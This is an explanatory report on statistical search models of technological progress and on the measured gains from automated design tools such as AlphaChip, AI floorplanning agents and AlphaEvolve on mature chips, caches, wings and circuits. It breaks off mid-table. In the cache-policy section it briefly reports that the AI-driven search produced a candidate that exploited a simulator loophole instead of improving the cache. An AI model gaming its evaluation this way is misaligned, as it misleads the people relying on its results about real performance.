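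For a metric with no upper limit, the pace of progress depends on how quickly designs become rarer as they get better, which statisticians describe by the tail of the distribution. The table gives the expected best result of random trials for four distributions.

| Distribution of designs | Best of 1,000 trials | Best of 1 million trials | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, from 0 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1.001-fold |
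| Normal, in standard deviations above the average | 3.2 | 4.9 | 1.5-fold |
| Exponential, in multiples of the average | 7.5 | 14.4 | 1.9-fold |
| Pareto with exponent 3, in multiples of the minimum | 13.5 | 135 | 10-fold |

In an exponential distribution, each extra unit of performance makes designs rarer by the same factor. Evenson and Kislev give the expected best of n trials as the average multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about ln n + 0.58. Each tenfold increase in trials therefore adds about 2.3 times the average. In a Pareto distribution, each doubling of performance makes designs rarer by the same factor, which is eight when the exponent is 3.

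Evenson and Kislev built their model after studying sugarcane breeding in Barbados. Breeders there first crossed plants at random and picked the best seedlings, releasing ten important varieties from 1902 to 1912 but only one from 1914 to 1928. In 1929 their station began crossing plants deliberately for particular traits, and by 1939 this programme had produced 14 important varieties. In those years the old programme tested 13,000 seedlings for each success. The new one needed 1,800 for each of its first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine, so it was far more productive but already slowing down.

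The breeders gained more from changing what they sampled than from running more trials. In Evenson and Kislev's model, basic research shifts the distribution of trial results, and in the long run technology improves as fast as that distribution shifts, however many trials people run each year. With an exponential tail, running ten times as many trials would bring a one-off gain of about 2.3 standard deviations, after which progress would return to its old rate. A superhuman designer that only tested faster would get this kind of one-off gain, but to raise the long-run rate it would have to speed up basic research.

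Samuel Kortum applied the same idea to the whole economy. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, set out to explain why American research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In the model, researchers draw from distributions that never change, so each improvement takes more research than the last. With a Pareto tail of exponent β, the best of K trials grows in proportion to:

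K^(1/β)

If cumulative trials grow by 4 percent a year and β is 2, performance grows by about 2 percent a year. This matches Bloom and colleagues' formula with b equal to β. Their estimate of b for chips, 0.2, would mean that designs twice as good are only 1.15 times as rare, and their estimate for corn, 4.5, would make them about 23 times as rare.

With an exponential tail, the exponent b is not constant. It equals one plus the current best, measured in multiples of the average design, so it would rise from about 8.5 after a thousand trials to about 15.4 after a million. A rising b is therefore weaker evidence of a physical ceiling, because b can rise a long way without one.

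Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, asked how steady growth could continue if the tail were thin. His *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) proposes that new ideas are combinations of existing ingredients. Each ingredient can be in a recipe or not, so N ingredients give 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and twenty make about a million. With an exponential tail, the performance of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes, so each added ingredient raises it by the same amount. Performance then grows at the same percentage rate as the number of ingredients.

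Kortum's model implies a constant flow of new patents, while Jones's implies a growing one. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fitted Kortum's model well. But in 2019 they received 186,000, and the yearly number of breakthrough patents rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century. Changes in patent law could account for part of the increase, but academic publications have also risen between five- and ninefold since 1970. This evidence favours Jones's model for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't identify the tail for any one technology.

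Nobody can test a billion recipes, so Jones's model assumes that researchers can reject most of them without a test. Jones quotes the economist George Akerlof's quip that most combinations are like chicken ice cream, and compares researchers with chess grandmasters, who find good moves without examining every line of play. The comparison makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. If it holds, choosing trials well matters more than running them quickly. A designer who could reject 999 of every 1,000 bad candidates without testing them would progress about as fast as one who ran tests a thousand times as quickly.

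Jones also proves that the next trial has about a 1/K chance of beating the best of the previous K, whatever distribution the trials are drawn from. The distribution's tail determines how large improvements are, but not how long they take to arrive. After K trials, there is an even chance that the next improvement will take more than K further trials. If the rate of testing is constant, a 20-year-old technology has an even chance of going another 20 years without an improvement, so random search alone could produce standstills like those in Sood and Tellis's histories.

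### Parts that must change together

McNerney and colleagues extend Muth's model to products with many parts. Changing one part affects others, and d is the number of parts affected, including the part itself. In each attempt, the model picks a part at random and draws new costs for it and the d − 1 parts that depend on it. It keeps the new costs only if the total for the group falls.

Suppose three parts must be redesigned together (d = 3), each part's new cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each part currently costs 0.1. A redesign lowers the total cost only if the new costs add up to less than 0.3, which has a chance of 0.3³/6, or one in 222. After engineers halve every part's cost, the chance falls to 0.15³/6, or about one in 1,800, which is one-eighth of what it was. Halving the cost of an independent part would only halve the chance of improving it again.

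The general rule has one more quantity, the intrinsic difficulty γ. The chance that a single part's new cost will fall below a low value c is proportional to c^γ. When γ is 1, low costs are as common as in Muth's factory, and a higher γ makes them rarer. All d parts have to come out cheap together, so the chance of success is proportional to c^(γd). A success reduces the cost by an amount proportional to c itself. Multiplying the two gives the average change per attempt, where m is the number of attempts and K is a constant:

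dc/dm = −K × c^(γd + 1)

Dividing both sides by c^(γd + 1) and integrating shows that c^(−γd) grows in proportion to m. After many attempts, the cost is therefore proportional to:

m^(−1/(γd))

The table applies this formula with γ at 1.

| Parts that change together (d) | Fall in cost after ten times as many attempts | Rise in attempts needed to halve the cost | Rise in attempts needed for a tenfold fall |
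|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 2-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 | 3.2-fold | 4-fold | 100-fold |
| 3 | 2.15-fold | 8-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 6 | 1.5-fold | 64-fold | 1 million-fold |

Under Wright's law, costs typically fall by about 20 percent with each doubling of output. If output is a fair measure of attempts, γd is about 3. If we measure performance as output per dollar, γd is also the b in Bloom and colleagues' formula. The model therefore gives a possible reason why b is so much higher for some technologies than others. This explanation doesn't require a performance ceiling, because costs in the model can keep falling toward zero.

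Adding more parts lengthens the slow start but doesn't change the long-run exponent. How the parts depend on one another matters more. Engineers can improve a part by redesigning any group that includes it, so its rate of improvement depends on the size of the smallest such group. Eventually the part that is hardest to improve accounts for most of the cost and limits progress.

McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven parts. When one part was a bottleneck, costs stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. When four parts were equally slow to improve, the jumps in each part averaged out and costs fell steadily. Depending on the design, the same process can produce either the stepwise progress that Sood and Tellis found or the smooth exponentials that Magee's group found.

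With three parts changing together, a designer would need a thousand times as many attempts to cut the cost tenfold. If it first made the parts independent, ten times as many would be enough. McNerney and colleagues therefore suggest reducing the links between parts. They also say that "an intelligent designer should be able to do better" than their random trials, but don't estimate by how much.

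Physics limits how independent a designer can make the parts. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) describes the engineer Daniel Whitney's argument that machines that carry power are harder to divide into independent modules than chips, which carry information. For example, two connected electrical parts must match each other to transfer the most power, and one part often has to do several jobs to keep a machine small. In a gas turbine, the need for cooling air makes the designs of the flame, the blades and the compressor depend on one another.

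Dependence between parts also affects how long a trial takes. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, argues that engineers can evaluate changes much faster when a technology divides easily into parts. Magee reports that yearly research spending rose from $150 million in 1965 to $9 billion in 2004 for turbines, and from $125 million to $28 billion for chips. Turbines improved by about 4 percent a year and chips by 35 percent. Chip spending in 2004 was only about three times turbine spending, so spending probably doesn't explain most of the difference in pace.

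### Landscapes with many peaks

In McNerney and colleagues' model, each attempt draws new costs independently of the old ones, so a search never gets stuck. Engineers usually modify the design they already have, which can lead to a dead end.

*The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues, 2000) treats a production process as a recipe, a complete list of its operations and how the factory carries out each one. Ten operations with five possible settings each give nearly 10 million recipes. The model's simulated costs match real records if the modellers choose suitable parameters, which is only modest support for the model. Its main value is that it lets one operation's setting affect how well the others work.

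The table below is a made-up example of a warehouse, with a score for each combination of equipment and layout.

| | Wide aisles | Narrow aisles |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift | 5 | 2 |
| Conveyor belt | 4 | 8 |

A warehouse with a forklift and wide aisles might score 5. Buying a conveyor belt alone would lower the score to 4, and narrowing the aisles alone would lower it to 2, so a manager who tests one change at a time would keep the forklift. Making both changes would raise the score to 8. The forklift design is a local peak on the design landscape, meaning that it scores higher than any design one change away, even though a better design exists.

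The biologist Stuart Kauffman, who first used such landscapes to study evolution, described them with two numbers: N, the number of parts, and K, the number of other parts that affect each part's contribution. If K is 0, each part can take its best setting independently, and the landscape has a single peak. If K is N − 1, changing any part alters the contribution of every part, so neighbouring designs have unrelated scores. If each part also has two settings, a design has N neighbours, and each of these N + 1 designs is equally likely to score highest. On average, therefore, one design in N + 1 is a local peak.

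The table shows this calculation for designs with 20 parts, each with two possible settings. Each part contributes a random amount between 0 and 1, and a design's performance is the average contribution.

| | No links (K = 0) | Every part linked (K = 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible designs | about 1 million | about 1 million |
| Local peaks | 1 | about 50,000 |
| Performance at a typical peak | 0.67 | 0.62 |
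| Performance of the best design | 0.67 | 0.80 |

When parts are linked, a setting that helps one can harm another, so step-by-step improvement usually ends at a compromise. With 100 fully linked parts, a typical peak reaches only 0.57, compared with an average of 0.5 for random designs. The best design with linked parts still beats the best one without links, because the parts can also help each other. A team stuck at 0.62, well short of 0.80, could mistake its peak for a ceiling.

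A superhuman designer could gain more by choosing trials well when the landscape is smoother. Suppose a dial has 1,000 settings, and performance falls steadily on both sides of the best one. Random testing without repeats would take about 500 trials on average to find the best setting, but a designer who used the results to narrow the range would need about 15. On a fully linked landscape, testing one design gives no information about any other, so finding the best of a million designs would require testing nearly all of them or calculating their performance from theory.

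Real landscapes probably lie between these extremes, with similar designs performing similarly. Kauffman, Lobo and Macready (2001), in *Method for optimal search on a technology landscape*, a patent application that reproduces their research paper, calculate how far from its current design a firm should search. They use landscapes on which neighbouring designs have correlations of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. For a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed performance, the expected gain from one trial, in standard deviations, is:

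| Current design | Trial of a neighbouring design | Trial of a distant, unrelated design |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Two standard deviations above average | 0.09 | 0.008 |

A firm with an average design should try a long jump to a very different one, because an average design is easy to beat. A firm with a good design should make small changes, because similar designs are also good and a distant one is probably about average. Small changes also cost less than changing many operations at once. Returns fall as the firm improves, even without the independent draws from one distribution that Muth's model requires.

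Small changes no longer help a firm at a local peak, so it can only escape with a larger one, and each successful long jump makes another success less likely. Long jumps to unrelated designs are independent trials, so Jones's 1/K rule applies to them. After 1,000 jumps, there is an even chance that the next success will take more than 1,000 further jumps. A designer working a thousand times as fast would cut a thousand-day wait to one day, but its waits would lengthen in the same way.

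Changing the order of the search may make it possible to avoid poor peaks. *Dealing with complexity* (2015) simulated problem solvers who faced a system of linked parts and began with only some of them. Adding the remaining parts in small steps could lead to a better final design than adding them in large blocks, though large blocks did no harm if added early. A designer could therefore improve the result by choosing what to work on first, without running its trials faster.

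### When combinations run out

Basnet and Magee bring several of these mechanisms together and add the supply of ideas. In their simulation, inventors combine existing ideas in pairs, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.25. Each idea is used in about one attempt per step, so the pool grows by 12.5 percent a step. This assumes that inventive effort grows with the pool.

They then let each new idea use any basic idea only once. A basic idea is one that puts a natural effect to use for the first time, such as trapping light inside a glass fibre by reflection. With n basic ideas, the pool can't grow beyond this many:

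2^n − 1

Ten basic ideas allow 1,023 combinations, and twenty allow just over a million. The number of combinations in use grows exponentially at first, then levels off as the unused ones run out, which produces an S-curve even without a physical ceiling.

In the model, a new basic idea arrives each time scientific understanding grows by a set factor, and each new idea doubles the limit. With five basic ideas at the start, the pool grew at a rate of 0.123 per step when that factor was 1.5. When the factor was 5, the rate fell to 0.039, and the pool stagnated repeatedly between discoveries.

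Technologies also differ in how much they gain from the common pool of ideas. Basnet and Magee's formula for a technology's yearly rate of improvement is:

improvement rate = A × (growth rate of the pool) / d

The number of parts that change together, d, comes from McNerney and colleagues. A describes how performance changes with size. Halving the dimensions of a transistor gives eight times as many computations per second in the same volume, so A is 3 for chips. Doubling the dimensions of a blast furnace roughly doubles output per dollar, so A is about 1. If a simulation step is one year, a technology with A = 3 and d = 1 would improve by 42 percent a year, and one with A = 1 and d = 6 would improve by 2 percent. Observed rates range from about 3 to 65 percent a year.

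This agreement is encouraging but loose, because the growth rate of the pool is an assumption. Basnet and Magee say that a separate test on patent data supports the role of d, but they describe the correlation between d and the rate of improvement as positive, while their formula requires a negative one. This may be a slip in the wording, but it leaves the most important part of the formula with less support than they suggest.

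A superhuman designer could combine ideas faster, and it could succeed more often by choosing better pairs. Either improvement would bring the limit closer. At 12.5 percent growth, the pool takes about six steps to fill the space that one new basic idea opens, so it keeps growing at that rate only if scientists find another basic idea every six steps. A designer who combined ideas ten times as fast would need new natural effects ten times as often, and finding them usually takes experiments.

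## How much automated design improves mature products

Search models explain why improvement slows, but they can't predict how much better a particular product could get, because nobody knows how rare its better designs are. One way to find out is to run a strong optimizer on a product that engineers have already refined. Finding a design 5 percent better shows that at least 5 percent improvement was possible. If the optimizer finds nothing better, either the product is close to its best or the optimizer is too weak.

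Some results look more impressive than they are. The old design may have been so poor that a few weeks of ordinary engineering would have brought the same gain. Or the optimizer may have only matched the old design's performance in less time, which saves effort but doesn't make the product better.

### Layout problems with a known answer

A chip can contain millions of small logic circuits, and software called a placement tool decides where each one goes. The tool is designed to keep the total wire length short, because long wires slow the chip and use power. Finding the shortest possible total is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Nobody knows the shortest total for a real chip, so engineers can compare tools with one another but not with the optimum.

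In *Optimality and Scalability Study of Existing Placement Algorithms* (2003), Chang, Cong and Xie got around this by building test circuits whose optimal placement they already knew. They packed equal-sized modules into a nearly square grid and added connections, each joining a group of neighbouring modules that fitted into the smallest possible rectangle. Then they deleted the positions and gave the placement tools only the list of connections. No connection could be shorter than it was in the original grid, so the total length in that grid was the optimum.

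Their small example has nine modules. The length of a connection is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around the modules it joins, in grid steps. Six connections join pairs of neighbours and have length 1. Two join three modules and two join four, and all of these have length 2. The shortest possible total is therefore 6 + 4 + 4 = 14, and a tool whose layout totalled 21 would score 21/14 = 1.5.

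The circuits in the main test had the same mix of connection sizes as 18 IBM circuits with 12,506 to 210,341 cells. Three academic tools and QPlace, a commercial tool from the design-software company Cadence, laid them out. On average, the wire length was 1.46 times the optimum for mPL, the best academic tool, 1.84 times for QPlace and 2.38 times for the worst tool. A perfect layout would have cut the wire by 32 percent for mPL and by 58 percent for the worst tool. On circuits ten times as large, QPlace's ratio rose only to 1.88, while mPL's rose to 1.71 and mPL ran out of memory on half the circuits.

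These gaps may not carry over to real chips. Chang and colleagues point out that every connection in their optimal layouts is local, whereas real circuits may also have connections between distant areas. All the modules are the same size, and the test ignores whether the wires would fit, so a tool that sensibly gives up some wire length to avoid crowding would score badly. *Locality and Utilization in Placement Suboptimality* (Cong, Romesis and colleagues, 2023) describes later test circuits that address some of these problems. One set includes long connections in layouts with a known optimum, and another has empty space and modules of very different sizes.

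### The AlphaChip dispute

Before a tool places a chip's small circuits, someone must position the large blocks, called macros, most of which are memory. In 2020 a Google team announced a system for this, later named AlphaChip, and published it in *Nature* in June 2021. AlphaChip learns by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. It places one macro at a time on an empty grid and receives a score when the layout is complete. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, it produces "superhuman or comparable" layouts in hours, while people need weeks or months. That phrase covers both better layouts and equally good layouts made sooner, and much of the dispute has been about which of these AlphaChip produces.

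The first challenge came from inside Google. In 2022 a team that included Igor Markov, who wrote the review of computing limits discussed earlier, argued that AlphaChip had beaten a poor version of simulated annealing. This older method makes random changes to a layout and accepts worse ones less and less often as the search goes on. The team reported that a well-built version beat AlphaChip. A Google review committee declined to publish the team's paper, concluding that its experiments did not support its claims.

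Cheng, Kahng and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, then rebuilt the parts of AlphaChip that Google had not released and tested it on public designs. They also found that annealing and human experts did better than AlphaChip. *Nature* began investigating the AlphaChip paper in September 2023. The investigation ended in the original authors' favour, and the journal told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". *Nature* published an addendum to the paper in September 2024.

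Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied to both critiques. They objected that the San Diego team had:

- skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other chips before it attempts a new one;
- used 26 programs to collect training experience, where the *Nature* work used 512;
- used half as many GPUs;
- stopped the training too early;
- tested on 45- and 12-nanometre designs, although Google's work was on 7 nanometres and below.

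The missing pre-training is the most serious of these. On one public processor, AlphaChip without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the quality it reached in 6 hours with pre-training. The reply also reports that in a blind test Google ran in May 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1 with 4 ties. Google used AlphaChip for 10 blocks of one generation of its AI chip, the TPU, then for 15 blocks of the next and 25 of the one after. Goldie and colleagues say AlphaChip's margin over human experts also grew with each generation.

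The San Diego team then reran the tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised). They started from the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, used 256 collecting programs, doubled the recommended training and added 7-nanometre designs. They also improved their annealing program, which now regularly copies its best layouts over its worst ones. The table gives their results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, at 45 nanometres. The last column counts one GPU as ten ordinary processors.

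| Method | Wire length (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | 4,569 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 4,512 | 896 |
| RePlAce, an academic tool | 26.9 | 4,485 | 0.3 |
| Human expert | 25.9 | 4,470 | under 12 hours of work |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 23.1 | 4,429 | 2.6 |

AlphaChip did worst on this chip and used the most computing. It came closer on smaller designs, and it had better overall timing than annealing in six of nine test cases. But human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with large designs, and Cadence's tool produced the shortest wires in nearly every case. Goldie and colleagues had objected that a recent commercial tool might have copied ideas from AlphaChip, so Cheng and colleagues also tried the 2019 version on a smaller processor, where AlphaChip's layout still needed 15 percent more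 wire.

In the table, AlphaChip's wires were 43 percent longer than those of the best layout, but its chip used only 3 percent more power. The large gaps in the 2003 benchmarks probably also correspond to much smaller gaps in speed and power. The score AlphaChip learns from is only weakly related to a chip's final measurements. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 layouts of one processor by this score and by their final measurements. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and below 0.1 for timing. A better optimizer would therefore gain little from improving such a score further.

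All the parties have an interest in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues invented AlphaChip, Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and Kahng is the senior author of RePlAce. Outsiders can repeat only the public tests, which suggest that AlphaChip was no better than the best existing tools on ordinary designs. It may well do better on TPU blocks, which resemble the chips it trained on, but Google keeps those designs secret. Google's use of the layouts in its own chips is good evidence that they work, but it doesn't show how they compare with the best layouts other tools could have produced.

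### Floorplanning with AI agents

In November 2026 a Chinese company compared newer AI agents with an engineers' layout. *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning* (Nova-Silicon Team, 2026) uses a single industrial design with 99 macros, which fill 71 percent of an L-shaped area. The largest macro is about 121 times the size of the smallest. The agents had to fit in all the macros while leaving enough usable space for about 235,000 other components and their wires. Standard software then placed those components and measured the result.

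The score runs from 0 to 100. Timing has the most weight, followed by congestion, or how much wires compete for the same space. The parts are multiplied together, so an excellent result on one can't make up for a terrible one on another.

| Designer | Layouts | Average | Best | Congestion | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layout by engineers | 1 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 94.2 | 93.5 |
| Nova-SI, the company's specialized system | 8 | 58.0 | 81.1 | 34.7 | 79.7 |
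| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model | 4 | 31.2 | 64.8 | 13.9 | 59.5 |

The other general agents scored between 15.5 and 22.7 on average. Some models could only read and edit files and could not view the chip in a design tool. Nine of their twelve layouts scored zero because blocks overlapped or crossed the boundary.

Nova-SI's advantage over GPT-6 Astra is fairly robust, since it remained above 22 points under all 2,187 variations of the scoring that the Nova-Silicon team tried. But GPT-6 Astra's best layout beat six of Nova-SI's eight. Nova-Silicon also had access to this design while developing its system, so Nova-SI might do worse on an unfamiliar chip. We can't tell from one design how the two systems would rank on others.

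The engineers' score is harder to interpret because their layout came from the original project, and nobody recorded how long it took, how many versions they tried or what feedback they had. We therefore can't conclude that people are better than agents given the same time and tools. Because a company keeps its engineers' best attempt, the fairest comparison is with the agents' best layouts rather than their averages, and those still fall 11 and 27 points short. The engineers' layout does show that a score of 91.9 is possible, so every agent could have improved by at least the difference between that and its own score.

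A superhuman layout could score only slightly higher than the engineers' layouts on this test. Part of the score depends on total wire length and the area of the logic, and neither can fall to zero. With about 20 metres of wire and logic filling 32 percent of the free space, which is typical of the good layouts, a layout with perfect timing and congestion would score about 97. The engineers are already within about five points of that. The score measures how far a layout misses its targets, so a layout that met every target easily would score about the same as one that only just met them. Measuring how much better a chip could be would require a harder target, such as a faster clock or a smaller area.

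The agents' layouts also varied widely. Nova-SI's best and worst layouts had nearly the same wire length and filled nearly the same share of the free space, but the worst had 30 times as much congestion. In one part of the chip, the worst layout squeezed the logic into narrow strips between tall columns of macros. Small differences in where the gaps fall can matter a lot, as is typical of the design landscapes with many peaks described earlier.

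Other recent results depend on the choice of baseline. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PDAGENT-BENCH*, found that models that can process images placed macros better than the leading automatic methods, provided that people gave them instructions. They compared the models only with other software, not with a finished layout by engineers. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, argue that earlier learning systems fall short of experts because they are optimized for short wires. They instead trained a system on 50 expert layouts of one design, and it came close to the experts on that design. Because this method imitates experts, it is a way to reach human quality faster rather than to exceed it.

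*ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that, without human help after the start, turned a written description of a small processor system into a complete layout that passed the final checks before manufacturing. This saves a great deal of human work, but the paper doesn't compare the chip with one that experts had tuned.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better programs instead of better layouts. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it as a pipeline of language models that improves an algorithm by changing its code. It works in a loop:

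1. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic way of scoring it.
2. The system picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
3. Language models write modified versions, a fast model contributing many ideas and a stronger one fewer but better ideas.
4. The scoring program runs each version and grades it.
5. The results go into the database, which favours good programs in later prompts, and the loop starts again.

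Like the factory in Muth's search model, AlphaEvolve tries many alternatives and keeps the good ones. But a language model chooses what to try, so fewer trials are wasted than with random changes. The approach depends on a scoring program, so it only works where a computer can grade a design quickly.

According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. On average, the rule recovers otherwise unused capacity equal to 0.7 percent of the company's total computing capacity. Google had been using it for more than a year by then. The saving lasts as long as the rule is in use, but it is a one-time improvement and does not add another 0.7 percent each year.

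AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a matrix multiplication circuit in the TPU. Engineers had already optimized this circuit heavily, and Google put the new version into an upcoming chip after checking that it still gave correct answers. Google DeepMind gives no figure for the area or power saved, so the example shows only that a mature circuit still had some waste.

A third improvement was large for one part of a system but small for the whole. AlphaEvolve sped up one operation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. An operation that runs 23 percent faster takes 19 percent less time, so this one must have accounted for about 5 percent of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

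Google chose to announce these successes, so we don't know how often AlphaEvolve found nothing. The mathematical results are more informative, because Google also reported the failures. On more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and found a better one in 20 percent. In separate work, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, from an algorithm Volker Strassen published in 1969, took 49.

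Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists newer results, some of them much larger. The logistics company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4 percent over what Google calls heavily optimized solutions, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. The original routes therefore totalled about 144,000 kilometres a year, or 400 a day. This was a small operation, and probably fewer people had worked on its routes than on Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve also suggested circuits for Google's quantum processor with a tenth of the error of conventionally optimized ones. Quantum computing is a young field, so a large gain there is less surprising.

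Google DeepMind also says that AlphaEvolve found better cache policies in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. A cache is a small, fast memory next to the processor. When it is full, the policy decides which data to discard, and a bad choice forces the processor to wait. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of search in detail. They gave AlphaEvolve the code of the best published policy, from 2022, and let it write new ones, which they tested on a simulated processor, measuring speed in instructions per clock cycle.

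| | Google's data-centre programs | SPEC 2006, a standard test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work on the problem | little public work aimed at these programs | contests and papers since at least 2010 |
| Gain over the best earlier policy | 5.3 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Search time | 2 days | 18 days |

The same system, working on the same kind of problem, gained almost six times as much in a ninth of the time on the test where people had done less work. This is the clearest evidence here that the maturity of the baseline matters, but the comparison is imperfect because the Google test used a four-core processor and the other a single core, and slower simulations can lengthen a search.

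The 0.9 percent gain is also similar to what people had been achieving. The 2022 policy beat its predecessor by 1.2 percent under the same conditions, and Gupta and colleagues observe that winning margins are shrinking. They estimate that their search was three to five times as fast as human researchers, so its main benefit on the standard suite was reaching the next small improvement sooner.

Automated search achieved larger gains when the processor could adapt to each program. One policy normally has to serve every program, but some of its settings can be changed after the chip is made. Tuning these settings separately for each program raised the gain over the best earlier policy from 0.9 to 2.4 percent, with a gain of 8.1 percent for one program.

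The search also produced a candidate that exploited a loophole in the simulator instead of improving the cache. Some of the models proposed policies that exceeded the memory limit, so people had to check that a real chip could run the final designs. Some gains on short simulations disappeared on longer ones. As with AlphaChip's score, a strong optimizer improves whatever the test measures, so a more powerful designer would need more careful tests.

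### Wings and radio circuits

Aircraft designers have used optimizers for decades, because simulations predict drag and stress fairly well. A wing's shape may depend on hundreds of variables, and testing each one separately would take hundreds of simulations for every small step. The adjoint method instead finds the effect of every variable on drag by solving one additional set of equations, which takes about as much computation as one more simulation. The optimizer then changes all the variables together in the direction that reduces drag the most.

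Lyu, Kenway and Martins (2015) applied this method to the wing of the Common Research Model, a public design representing a modern long-haul airliner. Using 720 shape variables, they cut drag at cruising speed by 8.5 percent without changing the lift. Starting from randomly distorted wings led to almost the same drag, so this problem seems to have few poor local optima where a search could get stuck.

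An airliner would probably gain much less than 8.5 percent. The study took the wing from a design that included a fuselage and optimized it alone, mainly for a single flight condition. A wing tuned so closely to one speed and weight usually does worse at others, and a manufacturer would already have refined its own wing for all of them. Both the old and new wings were simulated, so no one has flown the improved shape.

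Topology optimization goes further and determines where a structure should have material. It divides the available space into small cubes and gradually removes the ones that carry little load. In 2017 Aage, Andreassen, Lazarov and Sigmund used a supercomputer to do this for the inside of a full-size airliner wing, with about a billion cubes. The result had curved, branching supports like those inside a bird's beak. They estimated that it would weigh 2 to 5 percent less than the structures in current wings and save 40 to 200 tonnes of fuel per aircraft per year.

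Nobody has built this wing. Factories can't easily make such fine, irregular supports in a piece tens of metres long, and engineers would have to check it against more kinds of load and damage. A simplified version that a factory could make would lose some of the saving, which was already small. The main limit on wing structures may be manufacturing rather than the search for better designs.

In radio circuits, by contrast, the designs were built, but the baseline is less clear. At very high frequencies, the shape of the metal on a chip determines how signals pass through it, and engineers usually start from a few familiar shapes. In 2024 a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton trained a neural network to predict the behaviour of almost any metal pattern in a fraction of a second, then used it to search through patterns. The designs they found look random to engineers. The team had amplifier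 chips made with these patterns and confirmed by measurement that the chips worked over a wide range of frequencies.

The main gain was speed, since a search that took minutes replaced days or weeks of adjusting shapes by hand. The amplifiers compared well with other published research chips, but research chips aren't the same as a commercial product that a company has refined over several generations. The experiment shows that useful designs exist well outside the shapes engineers normally consider.

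### Gains and the maturity of the baseline

The table lists the least mature baselines first, but this order is a judgment because few of the sources record how much effort went into the earlier design. The percentages refer to different metrics, so 1 percent of Google's computing capacity may be worth far more than 10 percent off one company's routes.

Gains tend to be around 1 percent where many people had already searched hard, and 5 percent or more where they had not. Successes are more likely to be published, so the typical gain is probably lower than those in the table. But the search systems are improving. The cache experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 models from 2025, and a stronger model might find a larger gain on the same problem. A small gain is therefore only a lower bound on how much the product could have been improved.

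| Product | Earlier design | Gain | Built or in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum circuits | conventional optimization in a young field | error cut to a tenth | run on a quantum processor |
| High-frequency radio circuits | familiar shapes drawn by hand | mostly design time | research chips built |
| Delivery routes | one company's optimized routes | 10.4 percent | in use |
| Cache policy, Google's programs | best policies, designed for other programs | 5.3 percent | simulated |
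| Airliner wing shape | public research design | 8.5 percent less drag | simulated |
| Airliner wing structure | structures in current wings | 2 to 5 percent lighter | simulated |
| Training of Gemini models | code tuned by experts | 1 percent less time | in use |
| Data-centre scheduling | Google's production system | 0.7 percent of capacity | in use |
| Cache policy, standard suite | more than a decade of contests and papers | 0.9 percent | simulated |
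| Multiplying 4 × 4 complex matrices | best method since 1969 | 48 steps instead of 49 | proved |
| Macro placement, public designs | experts and commercial tools | no consistent gain from AlphaChip | simulated |
| Floorplan with 99 macros | engineers' layout | none (best score 81.1 against 91.9) | simulated |

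## Whether a superhuman designer shortens the curve or moves faster along it

Google's AI search found better cache policies in two days, a task that had taken people months. A superhuman designer that worked that fast could change a technology's S-curve in four ways. They are easy to confuse because each can make performance rise sooner when plotted against time.

### Four effects on the curve

The designer could put in more effort per year. If it made ten years' worth of design attempts every year, and each attempt improved performance as much as before, the curve of performance against effort would stay the same, and the designer would reach each point on it in a tenth of the time.

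A superhuman designer could also make more progress per unit of effort by choosing better designs to try. The technology would get through the curve in fewer attempts, so the curve would be shorter when plotted against effort. In the logistic formula, this means a larger k.

The plateau could be closer to the ceiling, because cheaper trials would make it worthwhile to search longer, as they did in Muth's model of a factory.

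A superhuman designer could also start the next method sooner. In the earlier example of three successive methods, the best available performance rose tenfold every 20 years. If the designer found each new method after two years instead, performance would more than triple every year until the designer ran out of methods.

| Effect | What would show it | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
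| More effort per year | More attempts a year, with the same gain from each | Larger gains per attempt |
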